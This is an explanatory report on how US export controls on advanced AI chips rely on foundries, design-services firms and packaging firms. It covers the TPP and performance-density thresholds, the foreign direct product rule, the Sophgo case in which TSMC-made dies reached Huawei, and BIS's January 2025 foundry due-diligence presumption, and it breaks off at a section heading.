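# Foundries and Chip Design Houses as Gatekeepers in AI Chip Export Controls

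## How an AI chip is made to order, and how US law reaches the factory

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial-intelligence models, to China and several other countries. American companies design most of these chips, but few own a factory. Nvidia, the biggest seller, sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest foundry, and Samsung runs another from South Korea. The export controls therefore depend partly on private firms outside the United States to notice when an order is misleading.

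The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, tightened its rules for foundries in January 2025. It did so after chips that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, turned up in processors from Huawei, which US rules bar from getting such chips. Foundries must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can meet one of a few listed conditions.

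A Chinese company that wants advanced AI chips can try to buy finished ones through a reseller, or design its own and find a foundry to make them. Checks by foundries, packaging firms and design firms mainly affect these custom orders.

### From design to data centre

Suppose a start-up wants its own AI processor. The start-up is the chip designer, which US rules call the "IC designer" (IC stands for integrated circuit). Its engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how fast they will run and how they will access memory, and they write the design as code. Nobody else has the files yet. The start-up also knows better than anyone later in the supply chain who will use the chip.

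Before a foundry can make a chip from its design code, someone has to place billions of transistors and route the wires between them in a layout that follows the foundry's manufacturing rules. Many designers hire a design-services firm for this, such as Global Unichip (GUC) in Hsinchu, Taiwan. According to TSMC's company profile *Global UniChip Corp*, GUC can start from a specification, lay out the chip, design the package and take on the manufacturing as a turnkey job. It also supplies ready-made circuit blocks, such as the interface to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. TSMC is GUC's only foundry. In a turnkey job, the design-services firm typically places the foundry order itself and delivers finished chips to its client. The foundry is familiar with the design-services firm but may know little more than the name of the start-up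 behind the order.

The foundry receives a layout file, usually in GDS format, containing every shape on every layer of the chip. It makes masks from these shapes and uses them to print the shapes on wafers, which are silicon discs 30 centimetres across, in a process that takes months. Each wafer carries many identical rectangles, each called a die once it is cut out. The foundry has the chip's complete geometry, but its only information about the chip's purpose is what the customer has declared.

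A die must be packaged before it can be used. The foundry may package it on its own line or send the wafers to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT). The packaging firm cuts the wafer, mounts one or more dies on a base, adds HBM stacks from a memory maker, and tests the result. It does not need the full layout file, but it sees how many dies and how much memory go into each package, which a foundry selling only wafers may not see. The packaged chips then go to the address given by whoever placed the order. They may pass through distributors and server builders before reaching a data centre, which may rent them out to remote users.

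| Company | What it holds | What it knows about the final use | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Specification, code, performance figures | Usually the most | Design files, to a design-services firm or foundry |
| Design-services firm | Code or specification, finished layout | What its client discloses | Layout to the foundry; in a turnkey job, finished chips to the client |
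| Foundry | Layout file, masks, wafers | What the party placing the order declares | Wafers, to its own packaging line or an OSAT |
| Packaging firm | Dies, memory, package drawings, test programs | A shipping address and a declared buyer | Packaged chips, to the designer, design-services firm or buyer |
| Buyer or reseller | Finished chips and a data sheet | Its own use, or its next customer | Chips or servers, to a data centre |

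### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on how powerful it is. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, and the most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090.a. The performance calculation is in the February 2025 correction to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

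The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Neural networks consist very largely of this one step. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. In practice, TPP is therefore the speed on a data sheet multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The TPPs of multiple processing units on a chip are added together.

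The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries introduced at about the 16-nanometre generation. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors to the package.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
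|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

For example, Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, meets both tests in 3A090.a. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold. BIS does not count the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for matrices with many zeros. The die measures about 826 square millimetres, so the performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

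The density test is meant for chips smaller than the A100. If an A100 were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would still be a 3A090.a chip. Without the density test, a designer could sell the halves freely and let the buyer wire them together. At the A100's density, a die must be smaller than about 265 square millimetres for its TPP to fall below 1,600, which puts it outside the entry.

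Padding the chip with idle silicon has limited benefit, because a chip that escapes the stricter entry can still fall under the less strictly controlled 3A090.b. A data-centre chip with a TPP just short of 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of advanced logic to escape both entries. Standard lithography machines print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the chip would need four very large dies. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, including many gaming cards, fall outside both entries if their TPP is below 4,800.

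BIS also uses TPP to decide how strictly to treat controlled chips. In January 2026, it moved to case-by-case review of licence applications for China for certain commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (BIS, 2026). Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, which is below the TPP limit.

### What a foundry can and cannot see

A foundry makes the masks and runs the manufacturing process, so it knows a die's area and can estimate how many transistors it has. BIS accepts a simple estimate, which multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre and the die measures 400 square millimetres, the die has at most 36 billion. The true count may be much lower, since no real design reaches the maximum density across the whole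 die. For borderline cases, the foundry can get a closer estimate by running standard design-verification software on the GDS file.

Computing speed is harder to work out, because the layout does not show it directly. Nvidia's figure for the A100 comes from 432 matrix units, each completing 256 multiply-accumulate operations per clock cycle, at 1.41 billion cycles a second. That makes about 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, or 312 trillion operations, because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two. A foundry engineer looking at the layout might well find 512 identical blocks, because the die has 80 more of these units than Nvidia switches on in the A100. The engineer would also need to know how many blocks the finished chip will use, what each one does in a cycle, for which number formats, and at what clock speed the customer intends to sell the chip. The legal definition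 adds to the difficulty, since BIS takes the speed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. The brochure therefore gives the foundry a reliable answer only if the designer is honest, since a dishonest one can print a lower number.

Before 2025, foundries had serious trouble detecting customers who misstated what a design could do, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an article by Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lin is a former TSMC lawyer and may be inclined to see the foundry's side, but the technical difficulty is real. Foundries can still see a die's size, the process it uses and whether it has connections for HBM. A very large die on an advanced process with those connections is unlikely to be a controller for a home appliance.

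A foundry cannot identify the end user from the chip itself, so it relies on contracts, company registers and the customer's word. A holding company in one country may own a designer in another, and the same die might go into a video server or a training cluster. BIS offers a voluntary form, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Model Certification for Purposes of the FDP Rule*, in which a supplier certifies to the next company that an item would come under US control if it went to certain places or users. A firm that receives the form still has to make its own enquiries. Because the form mostly passes information to the buyer, the foundry learns little from it about where the buyer will send the item.

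### How a factory in Taiwan comes under US law

BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply only to goods that are "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists goods inside the United States, goods of US origin wherever they are, and foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content, in most cases more than 25 per cent by value. A die that TSMC makes in Hsinchu for an Asian designer could fall outside all three categories.

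The foreign direct product rule closes this gap. It looks past the contents of the chip to the tools that made it. Under the main route in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, American jurisdiction travels in four steps:

1. A toolmaker uses certain controlled US technology or software to produce a machine for making or testing chips. The machine can come from the United States or from any other country.
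2. A foundry abroad installs the machine. If the machine is essential to production, BIS treats it as a "major component" of the plant. Production here includes inspection and testing.
3. The plant makes a chip that meets the parameters of 3A090.
4. The chip is bound for a destination within the scope of the rule. It is then subject to the EAR, even if it never comes near the United States.

US law also separately covers chips that are the immediate product of the listed US technology or software. In practice, the manufacturing equipment is enough to bring a plant under the law. Every leading foundry uses deposition, etching and inspection equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California, and a plant is covered if it has even one such machine.

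BIS has widened the fourth step. At first, the version for AI chips covered shipments to China and Macau. BIS (2023) extended it to more groups of countries, and in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, made it global. BIS formally withdrew most of that scheme in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the withdrawal left the worldwide reach of the direct product rule in place.

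Even when a chip is subject to the EAR, the exporter does not always need a licence, which is BIS's permission for the shipment. Whether it does depends on what the chip is, where it is going and who will receive it.

For AI chips, the most important destinations are those in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China is among them, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group. Exporters also need licences for two other groups, D:1 and D:4, with exceptions for some close partners. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips sent there would be passed on. Shipments to American-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

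A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needs a licence just as its parent would, because the requirement depends on where the parent is headquartered. BIS introduced this principle in November 2023, but some companies came to doubt that it still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule was rolled back. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A foundry therefore has to know who owns a customer as well as where the customer's office is.

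BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Some entries carry a footnote that attaches a stricter direct product rule. The rule for footnote 1 companies, such as Huawei, covers chips of any performance, including unfinished wafers. It applies if a plant used the relevant American equipment and either the listed company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user, or the item will go into something the company has ordered. Footnote 4 attaches a similar rule to companies that BIS associates with advanced computing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that in October 2023 BIS gave footnote 4 to two Chinese groups of AI chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and told foundries that they would need a licence to send chips to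 them or to anyone acting on their behalf.

These Entity List provisions depend on whether the foundry has "knowledge" that a listed company is behind the order. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer from a firm's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A foundry therefore gains no protection by choosing not to ask. Its liability is much less certain if it asks and is told a convincing lie.

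### Why regulators look to foundries

Controlling chips at the foundry is attractive partly because there are few foundries to oversee. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced logic dies in volume, and TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors. China's own leading foundry, SMIC, has to work without the best lithography machines. Finished chips pass through many distributors, server builders and cloud companies, and a reseller that gets caught can close down and reopen under another name. When BIS invited comments on its first AI chip controls, one respondent put the number of affected components, goods, software and technology in the tens of millions. An agency with limited staff can form a working relationship with three foundries, but not with every trader who handles a server.

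A foundry sees an order before the chip exists, so if it refuses the order, there is no chip to smuggle. BIS also has leverage over foundries that it lacks over shell companies, because foundries cannot run their plants without American machines and spare parts, and American companies are among their largest customers.

So the agency has given foundries more and more of the investigating. In their CSIS article, Lin and Harithas describe foundries as the main collectors of information about chip designers under the 2025 rule, with a duty to report what they find. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, calls for "robust due diligence" by foreign foundries, data centres and chip exporters, including on any direct or indirect ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

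The arrangement is odd because the foundry earns its money from the orders it is supposed to scrutinise. It also leaves large parts of the trade untouched. A reseller can divert a server full of Nvidia chips even if the foundry's check worked, because Nvidia was a real customer with an accurate data sheet. A Chinese company can also rent computing power abroad without any chip changing hands. BIS has to deal with both by other means. For rented computing, the November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s. Morrison Foerster identifies this threshold as one of the figures that industry may want to contest.

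The 2025 rule also burdens honest customers, because it defines its scope by manufacturing process and so covers logic chips at 16 nanometres and below, whatever their purpose. As Lin and Harithas point out, a chip far too weak to fall under 3A090.a can still be held at the factory if nobody BIS trusts will vouch for its performance.

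## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through Sophgo

Until 2020, TSMC openly made chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but TSMC could still supply it from Taiwan because the listing did not cover most chips made abroad. BIS closed that gap in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's orders. TSMC then stopped taking those orders (Fortune, 2024), and its shipments to Huawei had ended by 15 September 2020 (Taipei Times, 2024).

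Huawei lost its supply of the Ascend 910, an AI processor it had launched in 2019. The package held one large compute die, a smaller input/output die, four stacks of HBM and two blank pieces of silicon. TSMC had made the compute die on its N7+ process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei now had to rely on SMIC, whose 7-nanometre line in Shanghai began production in July 2021. SMIC struggled to make dies this large, which gave Huawei good reason to want TSMC's wafers. A source quoted in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 80 Ascend dies on each SMIC wafer were fully functional.

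The next version, the Ascend 910B, never had an official launch. It appeared on the Chinese market in 2023 and quickly became the most popular alternative to Nvidia's products, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024). Other reports put the first deliveries in 2022. Outsiders generally assumed that SMIC was making the chip.

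### Sophgo's orders

Sophgo was founded in 2019 and is affiliated with Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. It sells AI chips for specific tasks such as video analysis, so a foundry checking its website would have found a real company with real products. But there were reasons for caution. Taipei Times reports that Bitmain once worked with Huawei and introduced a former Huawei executive to Sophgo's board. In 2021, Taiwanese authorities raided Bitmain's operations on the island, and prosecutors accused two of its affiliates of illegally recruiting engineers.

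Sophgo ordered a die from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's processor. John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter to BIS that the resulting exports took place in 2023 and 2024 (quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar*, 2026). Sophgo was not on the Entity List in those years, so checking its name against the list would not have flagged the order.

### The 2024 teardown

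TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how they work, bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor, the Ascend 910B, for analysis. Foundries leave recognisable traces in the structure of their transistors and wiring, and TechInsights had already used such traces to attribute a Huawei phone processor to SMIC. heise online's *Surprise* reports that TechInsights found the Ascend 910B's compute die came from TSMC.

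That left three possible explanations. Huawei could have been using dies it had stored since 2020, TSMC could still have been supplying it directly or through others, or SMIC could have copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone thought. The stockpile theory was reasonable because Huawei had bought billions of euros' worth of chips before the cut-off, and at the end of 2023 it released a laptop with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020.

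heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reports that TechInsights matched the die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for high clock speeds. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 die on N7+, a different process, so Huawei could not simply have used leftover 910 dies. The stronger evidence came from TSMC's order book, where the chip ordered by Sophgo matched the one in the teardown.

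TechInsights issued its analysis on 9 October 2024, according to Taipei Times, but the report was not yet public when Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) broke the story on 22 October. The next day TSMC said it had notified the US and Taiwanese governments. Reuters reported that TSMC had also stopped shipping to an unnamed customer. A few days later Reuters identified the customer as Sophgo, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo After Chip Found* (2024). Moolenaar called the affair "a catastrophic failure" of US export control policy.

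Accounts differ on whether TSMC found the problem itself. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reported that week that TSMC had uncovered an attempt to order the Ascend 910B through a proxy and refused it. Later reports say that TSMC suspended shipments after the teardown. Both could be true if TSMC refused one order after filling others, but it cannot have refused them all, since the dies were already in Huawei's products.

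Sophgo and Huawei both issued denials. On 27 October, Sophgo said that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it. Some outsiders were surprised by Sophgo's involvement. heise online pointed out that Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes for its mining chips and could hardly do without them.

Huawei issued a narrower denial, saying it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rule change took effect. Read literally, that does not rule out buying dies that another company had ordered. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official later told the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

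### The listing and the second teardown

On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), says the companies were acting at Beijing's behest to further China's goal of making advanced chips at home. The announcement does not mention Huawei or the TSMC dies, so it is not an official finding that Sophgo passed the dies to Huawei, although the timing strongly suggests a connection.

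TechInsights (2025) then examined the Ascend 910C, which combines two compute dies in one package, and announced in August that it had finished its first analyses. On 3 October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with older HBM from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

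The finding contradicted Tom's Hardware, which had maintained in March that the 910B and 910C had nothing to do with TSMC, and that the foundry had been deceived only into making more of the original 910 die. In a reply that Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* quotes, TSMC acknowledged the connection. It said the die was the same one that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then. Huawei was still using up its stock a year after the deliveries ended.

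TSMC's reply covers only the Ascend die. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say they believe Huawei still uses shell companies to get other chips from TSMC, including network switch chips and a server processor made on the more advanced 5-nanometre process. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that has followed Huawei's supply chain closely. The evidence for these other chips is much weaker than for the Ascend die, because TechInsights had the die itself and TSMC confirmed making it.

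### How many dies TSMC made

The first estimates were fairly low. In October 2024, DatacenterDynamics relayed a report that TSMC had shipped "hundreds of thousands of chips" to Sophgo. That autumn, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had secured thousands of advanced wafers through Sophgo, Bitmain and other Chinese design firms, a volume it called low compared with SMIC's production of the 910B.

These two figures agree. CSIS gives the die's area as 665.61 square millimetres and calculates that about 80 dies fit on a wafer, so 3,000 wafers would carry about 240,000 dies.

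By the spring of 2025 the estimates were roughly ten times higher. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. CSIS did not derive the figure itself and qualified it with "if true." At 80 dies to a wafer, that many dies would require at least 25,000 wafers.

In April, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, put the number of chips matching the design Sophgo had ordered at nearly 3 million and said they had likely ended up with Huawei. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report, includes his figure but not how he arrived at it.

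A week later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo and received 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. The figures add up if each 910B uses one die, each 910C uses two, and none are lost in packaging, so they are an upper limit on the number of finished processors.

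In the autumn, SemiAnalysis had said that Huawei relied mainly on SMIC for its AI chips. It now concluded, partly from physical evidence, that TSMC had made the dies for the vast majority of them. According to Patel and colleagues, the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of both processors, and every sample contained TSMC dies.

The $500 million and 2.9 million die figures are compatible, although both come from the same firm. If all 80 dies on every wafer worked, 2.9 million dies would take about 36,000 wafers, at nearly $14,000 each. If only 60 worked, the order would be about 48,000 wafers at roughly $10,300 each, close to the $10,000 that analysts often quote for a TSMC 7-nanometre wafer.

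Reuters' reporting gives some support to the $500 million figure. Its sources said that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more under rules that allow up to twice the value of the transactions, which implies at least $500 million of business. But the sources, the think tanks and SemiAnalysis may all have talked to the same officials. The safest estimate is that TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies and perhaps close to 3 million. The early figure of a few hundred thousand now looks much too low.

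### What remains unknown

Nobody has publicly traced the dies from TSMC's factory to Huawei. In November 2024, Reuters could not determine how the chip had ended up in the 910B, according to The Express Tribune's *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). Unnamed industry sources told the Taiwanese outlet TechNews that a third party orders the chips and ships them to China, where someone separates them and packages them into AI processors (TrendForce, 2024).

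The teardown is consistent with that account. The packaging closely resembled CoWoS-S, TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its memory side by side on a slice of silicon, but TechInsights suspected it was a Chinese copy. If so, the dies left TSMC without memory, and a company in China completed the processor. The reports do not establish which company did this, who paid it, or when Huawei received the dies.

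Sophgo's role is also unclear. Moolenaar calls it Huawei's front company, but it did have its own business, and the public evidence does not show whether it merely submitted a design drawn by Huawei's engineers or had a larger role. An established designer that adds one order for someone else to its normal business is much harder for a foundry to spot than an empty shell company, which may have no website or a newly registered address.

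Sources disagree most about what TSMC knew. heise online argued that no company could order chips from TSMC without TSMC realising what it was producing, and that only an extensive redesign could have kept it from recognising a relative of the Ascend 910. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argued instead that a foundry cannot tell who originally developed a design or who will use it. But it said this order should have made TSMC suspicious, because a die with tens of billions of transistors is very expensive to develop and the customer was a little-known firm linked to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware.

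TSMC's engineers could probably see that they were making a large AI processor, but that does not mean they recognised it as Huawei's. Moving a design from N7+ to N7HPC means redrawing much of the layout, so a simple comparison with the old Ascend files might have found little in common. An engineer who had worked on the earlier chip might still have noticed a similar arrangement of blocks, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

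DatacenterDynamics cited early reports that nothing suggested TSMC had wilfully broken the rules. SemiAnalysis blamed weak vetting of end customers. Judging whether TSMC made an honest mistake or failed to ask questions would require knowing what Sophgo declared about the chip's speed and buyers, and what TSMC asked. None of that was public when Reuters reported on the investigation in April 2025.

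### What the rules required at the time

The order was a problem even if TSMC did not suspect Huawei, because foundries had needed a US licence since October 2022 to send the most powerful AI chips to any customer in China. Heim told Reuters that, because the design was for AI, TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China.

Figures for Huawei's later systems roughly indicate how powerful the die was. Patel and colleagues put the performance of a cluster of 384 Ascend 910C processors at 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. That is about 391 trillion per die, for a TPP of about 6,250 and a performance density of about 9.4. Both are well above the 3A090.a thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92.

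Whether the entry covered the die may depend on the date of each order. Before 17 November 2023, the entry covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This condition allowed Nvidia to sell versions of its top processors with slower connections to China. If Sophgo declared a slow connection in early 2023, the die might have been outside the entry then. BIS later dropped the condition, so a slow connection would not have exempted deliveries in 2024.

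BIS largely left the foundry to work out whether a licence was necessary. In October 2023, BIS extended the voluntary certification form to all versions of the direct product rule and said that companies could pass it up the supply chain as well as down. But the form was of little use here because it has no line for naming the final customer. Sophgo could have signed one without mentioning Huawei.

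The foundry was also supposed to watch for "red flags", circumstances that should make an exporter stop and ask questions before shipping. BIS has long published a list of them, including products that do not match the buyer's stated use. In October 2023 it added five more, numbered 15 to 19, for advanced chips. Numbers 15 and 16 concern customers who may be making such chips. Numbers 17 and 18 concern customers who supply Chinese supercomputer companies, or who plan to make supercomputers or chips that the rules would restrict.

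Number 19 was written for foundries. It applies when a plant that makes advanced chips knows that all of the following are true:

- the customer has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China;
- the product will contain more than 50 billion transistors;
- the product will contain HBM.

The foundry then has to resolve the doubt, because the product may need a licence. BIS chose the criteria because it thought foundries already had this information or could easily get it, and because a chip with so many transistors and HBM is very likely to be restricted. It asked the industry to suggest better criteria.

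### Whether the red flags would have caught the order

Sophgo's order clearly met the first condition. The company is Chinese, and 7 nanometres counts as an advanced process.

The transistor count is much closer to its limit of 50 billion. A 665.61-square-millimetre die exceeds that limit if it has more than about 75 million transistors per square millimetre. Analysts commonly put the maximum density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process at about 90 million, so a quick estimate from the die's area gives about 60 billion transistors, which is over the limit.

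A transistor count from the layout file could well have been lower than the quick estimate. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7-nanometre process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, the Ascend die would have about 44 billion and would pass. Its true count is not public, so the comparison shows only that the die could have passed on a careful count despite failing on the quick estimate.

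The result also depends on packaging that TSMC may never have seen. If a foundry knows that several dies will go into one package, it has to add up the transistors on all of those dies that it makes itself. Two of these dies, as in the 910C, would have about 88 billion transistors and easily exceed the limit, while one die, as in the 910B, might not. TSMC could have been shipping the same die for both products, in which case whether the die raised a red flag would have depended on what Sophgo said about the package.

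HBM presents a similar difficulty, because the finished Ascend processors contain it but the dies probably left TSMC without it. CSIS's industry sources say Huawei got its memory separately, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. However, a foundry can see the circuits that connect a die to HBM, and a designer would be unlikely to use so much of the die for them without planning to attach the memory. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so this is a good argument that TSMC should have treated the condition as met.

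TSMC could have responded by citing BIS's explanation that red flag 19 applies only if the company has "knowledge" that the criteria are met. A foundry that had not counted the transistors or asked how the customer would package the die could claim that it lacked that knowledge. The claim would be strongest if the customer had described a single die of 44 billion transistors for a video-analysis product.

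Even a clear red flag would only have led to more questions. BIS encouraged foundries to resolve such doubts themselves before applying for a licence, for example by getting more information from the company placing the order, which in this case was Sophgo. A false data sheet could have satisfied a foundry that wanted the business.

The flag also took effect only on 17 November 2023, so it could not have applied to earlier shipments. For the 2024 deliveries, it gave TSMC good reason to look harder at a Chinese customer's order for a very large die with memory connections. But it did not give TSMC a reliable way to catch a customer who was prepared to lie, and the order could go ahead unless TSMC found something wrong.

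### The letter of November 2024

The Commerce Department reversed that default for some of TSMC's customers within weeks of the teardown. It sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, a means of notifying one company that it needs a licence for certain goods. The department can send such a letter without the usual rulemaking process, and the recipient can no longer claim not to know about the licence requirement for those goods.

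The letter is not public. According to a source quoted in Reuters' report, which The Express Tribune carried, it covered China-bound chips made by TSMC at 7 nanometres or below that power AI accelerators or graphics processors. TSMC told the affected customers that it would suspend their shipments from Monday, 11 November. Caixin's *TSMC Suspends Shipments of More Advanced Chips to Mainland Clients, Sources Say* (2024) confirmed this with executives at a handful of Chinese AI chip designers, who said TSMC had given them no further details.

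The 7-nanometre threshold was easy to apply because a foundry always knows which process it is using. It also covered the process used to make the Ascend die. The threshold affected many companies with no known connection to Huawei, which was partly deliberate. Reuters reported that the suspension would give the US government time to find out whether other customers were diverting chips.

TSMC still had to decide which chips were for AI, and it could continue to ship phone processors made on the same process. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that TSMC was still making processors for the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi. According to Reuters, the letter also applied only to chips going to China, so a front company in another country could try to place the same order. The letter did not bind Samsung or Intel.

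BIS had sent such letters in 2022, to Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips and to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA about chipmaking machines, and later turned the restrictions into general rules. It did much the same this time, releasing a due diligence rule for all foundries on 15 January 2025, the day it announced Sophgo's listing.

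## The January 2025 presumption that an advanced die is a data-centre chip

On 16 January 2025, BIS published the foundry due diligence rule, which moved the burden of proof to every foundry and packaging firm within reach of US law. BIS expected compliance from 31 January, which gave these firms about two weeks to prepare.

### Which dies the presumption covers

BIS applies the presumption to "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". A logic die qualifies if it is made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or if it has non-planar transistors. Process names are now partly marketing, so BIS defines the 16/14-nanometre generation by a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap. The transistor test also covers some processes with larger numbers in their names, such as Intel's 22-nanometre process, introduced in 2012. Both tests depend on how a die is made, so the group includes processors for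 phones, cars and network equipment.

A note to entry 3A090.a requires the foundry to presume that the die is powerful enough to fall under the entry and that it was designed or marketed for data centres. Without the second presumption, a customer could keep a weaker die outside the entry by describing it as a gaming chip, and could claim a licence exception for some stronger dies.

The presumption also helps bring the die under US law. Without it, a customer could argue that its die falls short of the 3A090 parameters and so escapes the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS therefore added a cross-reference to that rule to remind foundries and packaging firms that the presumption applies there too.

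Only foundries and packaging firms must apply the presumption, and only when they ship a chip. Everyone else classifies the chip by its actual performance. The same phone processor can count as an AI chip when the foundry ships it and as an ordinary chip when its designer sells it on. The presumption does not cover goods classified under the control list's computer entries, such as a finished server. BIS expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to their designer or to a packaging firm.

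### Why BIS moved the burden of proof

BIS had concluded that the existing red flags and Entity List entries did not let foundries determine reliably whether a chip was restricted. Red flag 19 covered chips with 50 billion or more transistors and gave foundries no guidance on chips with fewer, even though these could exceed the 3A090 thresholds too. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and hire another company to build it into a more powerful package.

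Foundries that packaged the chips themselves had problems too. BIS understood that some contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file. It is also hard to judge a chip's performance from that file.

BIS therefore looked for facts that a dishonest customer could not easily misstate. It described the process node as "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and thought foundries and packaging firms could together establish the transistor count. But this made the test less precise. The node indicates little about what a chip can do, because a 7-nanometre process can produce a Wi-Fi chip or an AI processor.

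BIS presented the rule partly as help for companies, which had asked in comments on the earlier controls for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the thresholds. It promised them "objective, bright-line rules" and expected only 375 more licence applications a year. That estimate assumes that most orders will not need a licence, which is plausible because designers in Taiwan and US partner countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and BIS gave those designers an easy way to vouch for their chips.

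BIS also allowed shipments in transit on 31 January to be completed until 3 March. Chips that it had exempted from certain "is informed" letters during the previous twelve months stayed exempt under the new rule. BIS named no companies, but the exemption provision would suit TSMC customers that had lost their supply under the November 2024 letter and had since satisfied the agency.

### How a foundry overcomes the presumption

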